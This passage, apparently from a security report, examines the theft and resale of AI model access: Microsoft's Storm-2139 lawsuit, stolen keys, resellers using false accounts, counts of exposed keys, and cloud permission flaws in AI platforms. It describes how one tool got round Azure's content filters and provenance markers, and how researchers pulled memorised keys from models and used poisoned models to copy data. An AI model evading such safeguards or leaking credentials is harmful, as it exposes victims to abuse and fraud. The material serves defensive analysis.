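The thieves' methods had also changed since May. Amazon requires customers to request a model before they can use it, a step Brucato had called "more of a speed bump" than a barrier. By September attackers were making this request from the victim's account. Some had started switching off prompt logging, where earlier they had just avoided accounts that had it on.

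### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. It sued ten unknown people in a Virginia federal court that December, and two months later it named four of them. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) is the most detailed public description of one of these operations from end to end, but its claims about the defendants are allegations.

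According to the complaint, a user typed a description of an image into a program with a simple interface. The program passed it to a relay, which attached a stolen key and forwarded the request to Azure. The image came back the same way, and the relay kept a copy on a server rented from Amazon. Users didn't need to write any code or know whose key they were using. The keys came from several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

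The program also helped users get round the safeguards in Azure's image service, which checked each request for prohibited content and automatically rewrote the user's description to make it safer. Microsoft alleges that the program tried to stop the rewriting and reported when the filter had rejected a request, so that users could learn by trial and error which wording would get through. The program could also remove the hidden data that marked an image as AI-made. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

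A person with a paid account could have tried the same wording tricks. Stolen access made practising the jailbreaks cheaper and less risky, because Azure may suspend customers for repeated violations and a stolen key puts those violations on someone else's record.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, which accompanied the complaint, sorts the members of the network it calls Storm-2139 into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. The four named defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, are all creators or providers. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

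The complaint alleges that four of the users made abusive images of celebrities. Three others, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, accessed the service unlawfully but don't seem to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft found the network because of the prohibited images, so a relay whose customers all behaved like those three might have operated for much longer.

Microsoft's public statement and its legal complaint differ somewhat on how the thieves got the keys. The statement says they scraped exposed credentials from public sources. The complaint says that exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys is unknown, and it mentions a defendant with a history on a website that trades in data from breaches. The complaint is the better guide because Microsoft's lawyers had to stand behind it in court. The company also has some interest in the public statement's version,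 which blames customers for exposing their keys.

The case disrupted the group at least for a while. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, though the sender's motives are unclear and the number is unconfirmed. Others in the group's channels published the lawyers' personal details. By late February, Microsoft was asking for damages and a permanent injunction and preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

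The network also affected companies other than Microsoft. The complaint alleges that one defendant built a version of the relay for Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google credentials, and that others had versions covering several companies' AI services. A relay can switch between providers as easily as between keys, so a provider that blocks a relay may only shift its traffic to a competitor.

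### Where the credentials come from

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords, cookies and keys from infected computers. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles called logs, and give some away to attract subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a free batch that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch covered 5,871 machines in 162 countries, including one in Israel whose owner had downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game.

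Okta found 561 Anthropic login tokens in the batch, from 404 machines, and 164 had not expired. It also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two smaller services. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a thief who has copied a login token, because the token opens a session that has already passed the password check and any second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

Okta overstates its findings when it says in its summary that AI-related tokens turned up on most of the infected machines. This is true only if Google's general login tokens count, which also open a person's email and everything else in the account. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. Even an unexpired token may be useless if the provider has already ended the session. Still, this was one small, free sample, and Okta also found software that picks out the AI tokens in such batches and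 sellers offering "checkers" that test whether a token still works.

Other thieves, including TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM compromise, mainly target developers, who tend to hold more valuable keys than gamers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google found the group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

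Attackers sometimes don't need stolen credentials, because a company may set up an AI server that answers anyone who finds its address, without a login. To study the people who look for such servers, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up honeypots, decoys that appear vulnerable and record whoever attacks them. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The decoys imitated both model servers and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

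Pillar linked part of this activity to a marketplace. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three connected parties. One scanned the internet for open servers, one sent test requests to find which ones worked, and one ran the marketplace, which sold access to models from more than 30 providers. Techzine puts its prices at 40 to 60% below retail.

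Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to multiple attackers over 40 days, including the named campaign, although the total has since been credited to that campaign alone. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* gives the figure as 972 attacks a day, which works out at 36 days. Each session was a visit to a decoy, not a theft from a company. Honeypots record only the people who attack them, and someone with a good supply of stolen keys has little reason to look for open servers. The campaign Pillar described is evidence that people search systematically for open AI servers and that at least some of them probably sell what they find. It can't show how many real servers they got into, or how large this part of the trade is compared with stolen keys.

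### The Google and Mandiant investigation

Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. It has better evidence than the honeypot studies because Mandiant worked on several real intrusions that year, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North and South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In some of these intrusions, charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that some organisations' total charges reached $1 million before they cut off the access.

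According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key, a GitHub token or an active session token. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, got in through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users, where it tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained a live access token. Another group collected API keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts.

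Some intruders created extra accounts to keep their access, and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes the report on UNC6993, which tried to create new API keys and enable more AI services in the victims' projects, and soon ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another intruder repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to get around the limits on each one, and tracked spending on the victim's billing page.

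At several of the companies, the AI services had been off until the intruders turned them on, a tactic Sysdig had seen attackers attempt in 2024. A company that has never used AI can therefore get an enormous AI bill, and it is unlikely to be watching for one.

In one of the intrusions, the attacker went beyond free use of AI models and searched the victim's databases for passwords and sensitive data. The attacker also copied files in a way that Help Net Security's account links to data theft. Cloud credentials that give access to a company's AI models often give access to its data too, so a victim that treats the incident as a billing problem may overlook a more serious loss of data.

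Google also found that those who steal model access and those who sell it are often different people. It calls the sellers "LLM mixers". In one investigation, it watched two separate groups cooperate on the same victim. One mixer charged subscribers about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate plan. A thief who supplied this mixer with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left one victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

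Those figures work out to a little under $2 a call. That is plausible for coding agents, which send long stretches of code and earlier conversation with every request, though it would be very expensive for a chat message. At $60 a month, the mixer would need a month's fees from about 16,000 subscribers to take in what the victim lost in those few hours. The thieves earn far less than their victims lose, because they have no reason to economise. The mixer announced several outages on Telegram, and Google thinks victims probably caused them by finding the break-ins and revoking their keys.

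Shivam (2026) reports an even faster burst in a case from CrowdStrike, another security company, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. These could have come from a script or from a busy relay that sends many customers' requests through one account.

Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that the company had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 but that a real ecosystem was now emerging, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Infor.pl also reports an earlier Google finding that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled during the year. Rising prices suggest that demand grew faster than supply, and they are stronger evidence of growth than incident counts, which go up whenever investigators start looking. But Google sells both cloud services and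 security, and Mandiant sees only victims who call it in, who are likely to be large companies with large losses. A start-up that finds a few hundred dollars of odd charges will probably just replace its key. The near-$1 million bill may also be the one that Okta mentioned in September without naming the victim, so the two reports should not count as two cases.

### Accounts opened under false names

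Resellers can get cheap access without stealing from customers by opening many accounts and collecting the free credit that cloud companies and AI providers give new users. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service that openly told its buyers it did this. The service pooled accounts with a $100 bonus from Amazon behind a relay and charged 5 to 15% of the official price per token for Anthropic's models. An unprotected status page showed that it had 881 users. A second service, which also had fewer than 1,000 users, claimed to run on credits meant for start-ups. These can be worth up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

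Stolen and false accounts harm different parties. The owner of a stolen account gets the bill and may lose data. When the account is false, the provider bears the cost, and the reseller has no customer's files to read. A false account also gives only the ordinary access of a new customer, so it can't be used to reach a restricted model unless the applicant gets through the approval process, whereas a stolen account may already have been approved.

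The two look alike to the buyer, and price doesn't reliably distinguish them. Google reasoned that the $60 mixer could make a profit only with stolen keys, and it had also seen the stolen keys arrive. But Okta's reseller undercut the official price by at least 85% using bonus credits. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%. Sellers can also keep prices down by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one advertised.

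Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account, so they evidently treat bans as a routine business expense. One seller told Okta that an account he had "created" for $40 was better than a hacked one because it would last longer. The reasoning is sound, since a false account has no real owner to complain. However, the seller was a known fraudster, and his account was a free trial that never became the promised paid membership.

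The extent of false registration is unclear. Okta's best-known figure is 105,000 automated attempts to sign up to one AI video company from 251 IP addresses. Its summary for general readers places these attempts within one month of 2026, but its technical article gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026. That is an average of more than 3,000 attempts a day if the summary is right, or fewer than 100 a day if the technical article is. Okta does not say how many attempts produced a working account.

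Espionage groups use these methods too, not only people looking for cheap access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two hacking groups that it links to China. One tried to use a script that opens premium AI accounts, handles the identity checks and immediately cancels the accounts. The other, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google doesn't say that either group stole accounts from customers. The groups appear to have wanted a steady supply of disposable accounts that nobody could trace to them.

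Pooled accounts, whether stolen or false, are also useful for distillation because they spread out the requests. Techzine reports that attempts to extract Google's models sometimes exceed 100 million prompts. A relay operator may not need to write the prompts itself, because it sees all of its paying customers' prompts and the model's answers. Okta notes that it can sell these records or use them for distillation. The same stolen keys could therefore be used for both resale and distillation, though this doesn't show that OpenCode was right to call its breach a distillation attack.

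### Is this only billing fraud?

Most of what these sellers offer is access to public models that anyone in a supported country can buy. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it for no fee. A sceptic could therefore call the trade payment fraud, much like the sale of hacked streaming accounts, because the victims lose money but nobody gains a capability that was out of reach.

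This is probably right for most of the volume. Sysdig's sample was nearly all role-play. Three of the people Microsoft sued apparently made nothing objectionable. Someone who pays $60 a month instead of $200 for help with programming is looking for a discount, and would do the same work with a legitimate account.

The two espionage groups Google describes probably weren't trying to save money, since a hacking group that works for a government can afford a subscription. But such a group can't easily buy an account from the provider without being traced, because a legitimate customer gives a payment card and usually connects from a traceable address. Many resellers take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details, though they can read every prompt and may sell it. A group with the skill to run its own relay avoids that problem, and one of the two seems to have done so.

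The trade gives people access to models in places where the providers don't sell it. Okta says that the Chinese-language market appears much larger than the English-language one, and that it serves people who are barred from American models by China's rules or the providers' own. Most of these buyers presumably have ordinary work to do, like Sysdig's student. How much harm this causes depends on what the restrictions are for. If they exist to keep frontier models away from particular military or industrial users, a relay that doesn't check its customers' identities defeats them, even if most customers are harmless.

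John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, worries most about scale. He argues in World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起* that attackers want to outdo defenders in how much they can attempt, and that agents running on stolen tokens let them do so. A large automated attack that might not be worth the list price could be worthwhile if someone else pays, while defenders still pay for their own model use. This prediction is sensible, but little public evidence supports it so far. Google's figures include the number of calls the thieves made but not their purpose. TechRadar does report that one intruder used hijacked access for a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, that used an AI model to choose which commands to run.

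Weaker filters are a rarer benefit of a stolen key, which normally comes with the same safeguards as a bought one. The Storm-2139 tool therefore had to work around them. However, according to Microsoft's complaint, approved Azure customers can take full control of the content filters, and some can have abuse monitoring turned off, in which case Microsoft stores none of their prompts. These customers have good reasons, such as handling confidential data. A thief with one of their keys would get the same settings, and Microsoft might have no stored text to examine afterwards.

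Open-weight models only partly reduce the concern about stolen access. Someone who wants privacy and no filters can run such a model themselves, and Techzine reports that another group linked to China does this to avoid the monitoring on commercial services. But large models need expensive hardware, which that group got by breaking into other organisations' servers. Free models also don't seem to be a full substitute, since thousands of people evidently pay for illicit access to Claude and GPT models when they could download another model for free.

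The sceptic's description therefore fits most buyers but not the few who matter most for security. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many of these few there are. The relays hide them from the providers, and Sysdig's sample could not capture careful buyers.

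## Counts of exposed keys in public code, websites and apps

Thieves can find some keys without breaking into anything, because developers publish them by mistake. Researchers have counted these keys in public code, on websites, in phone apps and in text written by AI. Totals range from six keys to more than a million, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### How researchers count keys

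To count exposed keys, researchers first choose what to search, such as all the public files on a code-sharing site or a random sample of apps. They then look for strings in the format of a key, which is easy when all of a provider's keys start with the same few characters. They remove duplicates, since one key may appear on thousands of pages, and check whether each key is live, meaning that the provider still accepts it. Academic teams usually also notify the owners and check weeks or months later which keys still work.

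In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys. They used an archive from September 2025 that holds each site's landing page and every file a browser loads with it. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, found about 2 million possible keys to 14 services. The team tested these with harmless requests, such as asking which account a key belonged to, and 1,748 worked.

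That is fewer than one in a thousand, mostly because the scanner's pattern for GitHub tokens also matches tracking IDs and other harmless strings. That pattern produced about 1.9 million of the candidates. OpenAI's keys are easier to recognise, and 181 of 1,037 candidates worked. Demir and colleagues think the rest were mostly genuine keys that had already been revoked or replaced.

OpenAI was the only AI company among the 14 services, so the count leaves out keys for Claude and Gemini. It includes 283 live keys to Amazon's cloud and 73 to Microsoft's. Some of these may give access to AI models, as the stolen cloud credentials in the LLMjacking cases did, but the team didn't test for this. These sites therefore probably exposed more than 181 keys that could run a model.

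Most of the exposed keys were in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to its visitors' browsers. A developer may keep a key in the server's private settings, as usually recommended, and still leak it when the software that builds the site copies the setting into a public file. A scan of the developer's source code would miss this key because it never appears there. Scans of websites and scans of source code therefore find partly different keys.

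### Public code

The largest figure comes from GitGuardian, the company that found the xAI key. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) says that 1,275,105 secrets for AI services leaked on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. That is about 4% of the 28.65 million new secrets of all kinds reported in Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* (2026). Part of the growth is because developers published 43% more changes to public code in 2025. Leaks of AI secrets per change rose by about 27%.

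This count comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and decides what to include as an AI service. Help Net Security mentions search and agent software alongside model providers, so some of the counted secrets may not give access to a model.

Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, scanned a collection of 224.6 million public GitHub projects gathered up to August 2025 for training AI models. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, 543,699 different credentials in it still worked. The largest group was 69,041 Google keys with access to Gemini.

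The company excluded more than 3 million other Google keys because they gave access only to Maps and other services that it didn't consider sensitive. Counting every Google key as a Gemini key would have inflated the Gemini count more than 40-fold. Gemini's lead over other AI services in exposed keys may be partly due to GitHub's filter, which blocks many types of secret before publication but lets Google keys through by default.

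Coding agents have created a new way to leak keys. When a user lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a command without asking again, the agent saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password or key in it. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that they contained 2,539 secrets, and that keys to AI models were among the most common types. Claude Code normally sets the user's computer to exclude the file from published code, but that setting doesn't carry over when the project is copied to another machine.

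GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of the code changes made with Claude Code, against a baseline of 1.5%, according to a summary on daily.dev. The higher rate doesn't establish that the agent is more careless than a person, because people may use it more for new projects that connect to many outside services and so have more keys to leak.

### Phone apps

The safe way for an app to use a hosted model is to send requests to the provider through the developer's own server, which holds the key and checks who is making each request. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how many iPhone apps do this. They found 5,619 AI apps in the US App Store, drew a random sample of 1,092, and were able to install and use 444 of those for free.

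Testers ran each app on a phone and recorded what it sent over the network. They then repeated the request once from a computer, with a harmless prompt. The repeated request succeeded for 282 apps, or 64%.

That headline figure combines problems of different severity. Only 54 apps, or 12% of the total, sent a provider's own key, and 42 of them sent an OpenAI key. In 28 of the 54, the same request contained the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, so the leak exposed some of the developer's work as well as the account.

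Another 92 apps kept the key on a server that answered requests from anyone. These apps leaked no credential, but the developer would still pay for a stranger's use. The other 136 sent a token that worked only with the developer's server. Calling this a leaked credential is a stretch, because the tester's phone was supposed to have the token. However, a user can extract the token from the app and run other prompts at the developer's expense.

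The true number of vulnerable apps could be higher, because every attempt to read the traffic of 85 apps failed. Most of the vulnerable apps were small, with a median of 16 user ratings, but 15% had more than 1,000.

### Keys that agents and models give away

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that an AI agent loads for a particular task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined 17,022 skills, a random 10% of those on one marketplace. They found 1,708 problems with credentials in 520 of them, and judged 83 of the 520 to be deliberately malicious.

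The most common mistake was printing a credential while the skill ran, usually in a message left over from testing. Normally, only the person at the screen would see it, but an agent passes the printed text to its model, and someone can then ask the model for the credential.

Only 107 skills, or 0.6% of the sample, had a real credential written into their files. About 30% of those credentials were API keys, for services of all kinds. Chen and colleagues describe nearly 90% of the affected skills as exploitable, but they ran the skills with fake credentials, so this figure is the share that would expose a key a user gave them, not a count of live keys.

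Language models can also memorise keys from the code they are trained on. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows six keys obtained from three deployed models. Five were for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and one was for Google. Qwen3-27B produced three, Claude Haiku 4.5 two and GPT-Codex 5.3 one.

The team found all six keys in public code on GitHub, which is good evidence that the models hadn't invented them. A thief could therefore have found the same keys with a search. A memorised copy becomes more useful to a thief once the public one is gone, because the owner can delete the public file but can't remove the key from the model. The team didn't test whether the keys worked, and the six are examples, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

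In a separate laboratory test, Zhao and colleagues trained small models on 100 real keys from each of five services and recovered 35 to 49 of every 100 on average. But the models also generated many fake keys in the right format. Only about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys they produced were real.

Counts of exposed keys in AI-written text can include keys that the AI made up. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, scanned nine days of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found 572 strings that matched key formats, posted by 101 agents, including at least one in Anthropic's format. They don't report checking whether any of the keys worked. Some may be real keys that agents took from their owners' settings, but others may be inventions, examples or duplicates. The scan is a reason to look more closely at what agents post, but it doesn't establish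 that 572 keys leaked.

### How long a leaked key keeps working

Demir and colleagues searched older copies of the web archive for the live keys they had found, and the keys had been public for 12 months on average. Some had been public for the full five years that they checked. The live credentials that Truffle Security found in public code had been exposed for a median of more than two years. Half of the live Gemini keys had leaked by February 2025.

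These figures are probably too high for a typical leaked key. Both teams started with keys that still worked, so a key that its owner revoked the next day would almost never be in the sample. A better method is to follow all the keys that leaked in one period. GitGuardian did something like this and, according to daily.dev, found that 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026. That figure covers every kind of service, and the figure for AI model keys may differ.

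Website operators who are told about a leaked key often delete it from the page without revoking it, so the key still works and archived copies of the page may still contain it. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails, of which 58% bounced, and reached the operators of 1,727 websites. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on the web had fallen by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865.

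OpenAI keys disappeared from websites faster than any other type, with exposures down 71%, but many of their owners, like those of other keys, didn't revoke them. After 172 days, 660 of the keys for all services still worked. By then the number of exposures had risen again to 1,019, perhaps because some sites had accidentally republished their keys. The study had no comparison group of owners who weren't emailed. Still, only about 10% of exposed keys normally disappeared in their first month, so the emails probably made a difference.

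Several owners who did nothing told the researchers that their keys were safe to publish because they could only read public data, though some of these keys had wider permissions. One developer had disguised a key so that scanners wouldn't flag it, and asked the researchers which version of the disguise they had seen through.

In the iPhone study, Gao and colleagues also notified the developers of all 282 apps and repeated their requests 90 days later. The servers refused the request for 78 apps and still answered it for 66, which confirms that 23% remained exploitable. Most of the others were unreachable or returned an error. The abstract's figure of 72% counts every app outside the 78 as exploitable, including 83 that the team could no longer reach.

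The number of repairs also looks too high. For 51 of the 78 apps, the server had rejected an expired token, which it may have been designed to do from the start. Developers clearly made a change in only 27 apps, revoking a key for 15 and adding a login check to an open server for 12. Expiry dates did not protect some of the other apps, including one whose token was valid for 100 years and one whose server accepted a one-hour token 128 days after it expired.

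Keys also stay public in copies of a project made by other people. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed about 92% of the skills that had credentials in their files. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies that don't update when the original does. These credentials are harmless if their owners have revoked them, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many did.

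### Matched, live and abused keys

Most of the available counts cover matched keys, which have the right format, and some cover live keys, which still work. None cover abused keys, meaning those that somebody has used without permission.

| Count | Where the researchers looked | Matched | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub code, 2025 | 1,275,105 secrets for AI services | Live and dead secrets counted together |
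| Truffle Security, in Cybernews | Public GitHub code up to August 2025 | More than 3 million Google keys | 69,041 with access to Gemini |
| Demir and colleagues | About 10 million websites | 1,037 possible OpenAI keys | 181 |
| Gao and colleagues | 444 iPhone apps | 421 apps | 282 apps, 54 of them with a provider's key |
| Zhang and colleagues | Moltbook posts and comments | 572 possible keys to any service | Not tested |
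| Zhao and colleagues | Three deployed models | 6 keys | Not tested |

The share of matches that are live keys varies too much to estimate the number of live keys from the number of matches. It was 18% for OpenAI keys on websites and 85% for keys to the messaging service Telegram. Most keys may be dead even when their format is unmistakable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* describes a GitGuardian test of 4,802 leaked GitHub app keys, of which 474 still worked.

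Matching can also miss real keys. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search apps that other researchers had already scanned, and found an OpenAI key that the earlier tools had missed. Truffle Security used the same scanner as Demir and colleagues, so both counts would omit keys in any format that the scanner doesn't recognise.

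Checking whether a key is live means using someone else's credential, so researchers test as little as they can. Demir and colleagues identified 557 types of credential but tested only the 14 they could validate safely, and recorded only whether the service accepted each key. Gao and colleagues sent at most one request per credential and kept the responses very short. Zhao and colleagues sent no requests. These limits are reasonable, but they leave it uncertain whether some keys work. For example, a key that has reached its spending limit may fail the test but work again the next month.

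Abuse is harder to measure than exposure, because only the provider and sometimes the owner can see how someone has used a key. Thieves can act quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a case Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's AI agent searched GitHub, found a leaked credential for Microsoft's cloud, and began copying data from a store of passwords and keys five minutes after the search started. In a GitGuardian experiment, a similar agent found eight of nine secrets researchers had planted in a test project, even when its instructions didn't mention secrets.

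The five minutes in Microsoft's case are counted from the start of the search, not from the leak, so they don't show how long an ordinary key is public before a thief finds it, or whether one ever does. The number of abused keys can also exceed the number of live ones, because an owner who gets an enormous bill from abuse will usually revoke the key, which removes it from the live count.

### Which models the keys open

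None of these studies reports what share of the keys opens a restricted model, and it is unknown whether any would give a thief a capability that the provider withholds from the public. A successful test shows that the provider accepts the key, but not which models its owner may use. For most of these keys, the likely harm is a bill for the owner, and sometimes a leak of stored files.

Some providers let a key's holder request a list of available models at no cost, so researchers could see which models an exposed key can reach without sending a prompt. Gao and colleagues requested such lists in some of their tests, but they report only whether the request succeeded, not which models were listed. GitGuardian did look at the models when it examined the xAI key.

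Demir and colleagues did something similar for GitHub, tracing 119 live tokens to 9,720 code projects, 4,270 of them private. A single token reached 3,496 projects. The same check on the 181 OpenAI keys would have been informative, though a list of the models each key could reach might not show whether a tenant's safeguards were switched off.

Probably only a very small share of exposed keys can open restricted models, since few tenants have approval to use them. Even a small share could matter, though. If one in 10,000 of the live Gemini keys opened a restricted model, that would be about seven keys. The website sample is too small to detect a rate that low. Even if researchers had checked all 181 OpenAI keys and found no restricted model, the true share could plausibly be as high as 1.6%.

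The counts may also cover the wrong places. A free phone app has little reason to use a restricted model, and a company that has approval for one probably keeps most of its code private. According to the summary on daily.dev, GitGuardian found that internal code projects are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. Researchers who scan the public web can't see those projects, which a thief who breaks into a company could read.

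## Security tests of AI platforms: excess permissions and broken tenant boundaries

Scans of public pages can find a key, but they seldom show what it can access inside a company's cloud account. Security researchers test this by attacking a platform themselves, usually from accounts they have opened for the purpose, and they tell its owner before they publish. Their reports give more technical detail than most descriptions of real incidents. The reports don't show how common the failures are, because the researchers choose where to look and presumably publish mainly when they get in. Most of the researchers also work for companies that sell cloud security.

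### Service accounts that can do too much

Programs in a cloud account run under service accounts, and whoever sets up a service account decides its permissions. Assigning a broad role is quicker than listing exact permissions, so a service account for producing nightly reports may also be able to create keys. An intruder who takes over the reporting program can then create keys that still work after the company repairs the program. If the service account can also change the project's settings, the intruder can switch on a model service the company has never used, as happened in some of Mandiant's cases.

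Permission to deploy a model can be riskier than it looks, because a deployed model runs under a service account that may have access to much more than the person who deployed it. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two tests of this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models.

In the first test, the researchers had permission to create custom jobs, which run a customer's own code while training or adjusting a model. Vertex AI ran the job under a service account that Google manages. By default, this account could read, change and delete every file in the project's storage and read every table in its data warehouse. It also had permission to request access tokens for service accounts. Anyone allowed to create custom jobs could therefore reach data that their own account couldn't open.

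In the second test, the researchers deployed a poisoned model, altered to run their commands, in their own test project. A real attacker could publish such a model and wait for a company's employee to download and deploy it. The model's service account had only read access, which was enough to copy every other model deployed in the project.

Some of these were language models that Google's console did not let customers export. For these, the researchers copied the adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model. An adapter may reveal what a company taught its model but is of little use without the base model, and Unit 42 doesn't report obtaining one. The test exposed a customer's private work but not Google's own model weights. Google has fixed both flaws. Neither gave one tenant access to another, since everything the researchers copied from customers' storage belonged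 to a single project.

Researchers have since found the same weakness in other parts of Vertex AI. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, found that default settings in two features let users with few permissions take over more powerful accounts managed by Google. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, tested one of these features, which runs AI agents. The researchers built an agent with a tool that revealed the credentials of the agent's default service account. These credentials let them read every file in the project's storage. They could also download private software images that form part of Vertex AI, which might help an attacker look for further flaws.

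The machine that ran the agent also had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't remove them. By default these scopes gave no access to those services, because the service account lacked the separate permission it needed. If an administrator had later granted that permission, the scopes would not have limited the agent.

Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts the agents use. It advises customers to supply their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Google also told Unit 42 that the default account can't alter the production images, so an attacker couldn't use it to tamper with software that other customers run. The researchers don't mention any cut in the default permissions, so the safer arrangement seems to depend on customers knowing about it.

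For all of these attacks, the attacker needs an account in the project or has to get someone with one to deploy a hostile model or agent. The excess permissions then expand this limited access to much of the project's data.

### Public keys that gained access to Gemini

A key's permissions can also grow after its owner has published it. For more than a decade, Google told developers that some of its API keys weren't secret. It instructed Google Maps developers to paste the key into their web pages, where any visitor could read it. The key identified the project to bill and did little else.

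That changed with Gemini, as Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. When anyone switched on the Gemini API in a project, the project's existing keys could use it too, unless someone had restricted them. Google gave no warning. Suppose a developer put a map on a company's website three years ago, and last month a colleague switched on Gemini to test a prototype. A stranger could now copy the key from the map, run Gemini at the company's expense and read the documents the colleague had uploaded.

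Leon works for Truffle Security, which found 2,863 live keys of this kind in a November 2025 archive of public web pages. The keys' owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google.

One of Google's own keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before Gemini existed. With Google's agreement, the researchers used it to request a list of available models, and the request succeeded. Leon concludes that the key had gained full access to the service, but the test proves only that Gemini accepted the key, since the researchers rightly stopped there. Leon also writes of access to "Google's internal Gemini" but doesn't publish the list, so it is unclear whether the list included any model that ordinary customers couldn't use.

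Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after seeing examples from its own websites. As Google announced, the Gemini API has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June 2026. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Google also plans to end support for the old type of key by September and replace it with one that is tied to a service account and works only with Gemini by default. Until then, a thief could still use a published key if its owner had explicitly allowed it to access Gemini.

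Truffle Security also relays developers' reports of large bills of $1 million, $10,000 at a small Canadian business, and $82,000 within 48 hours in a Reddit post. Nobody has publicly confirmed these figures. The Reddit post concerns a stolen Gemini key, which may never have been a map key. The reports are better evidence of how much a leaked Gemini key can cost than of how often an old key's new permissions caused such bills.

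### Running a customer's model means running the customer's code

Some platforms run models that their customers supply, and a model file can contain instructions as well as numbers. Developers often save models in pickle, a format for storing objects from the programming language Python, and a pickle file can run commands as soon as a computer opens it. Customers' training jobs and applications are also programs. The platform therefore has to assume that some customers' code is hostile and keep it away from everyone else's data. The problem mainly affects platforms that host other people's models, because customers who only send text to Claude or GPT don't supply code.

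In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, published tests of three AI platforms. The first was Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets and can run models on the company's machines. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and flagged dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because many developers still used the format. The researchers uploaded a private model with commands hidden in its pickle file. When they sent the model a prompt, the commands ran on a cluster of machines that handled many customers' models. The researchers then obtained the identity of the machine running their model, which had more privileges than the model did, and used it to read secrets stored on the cluster.

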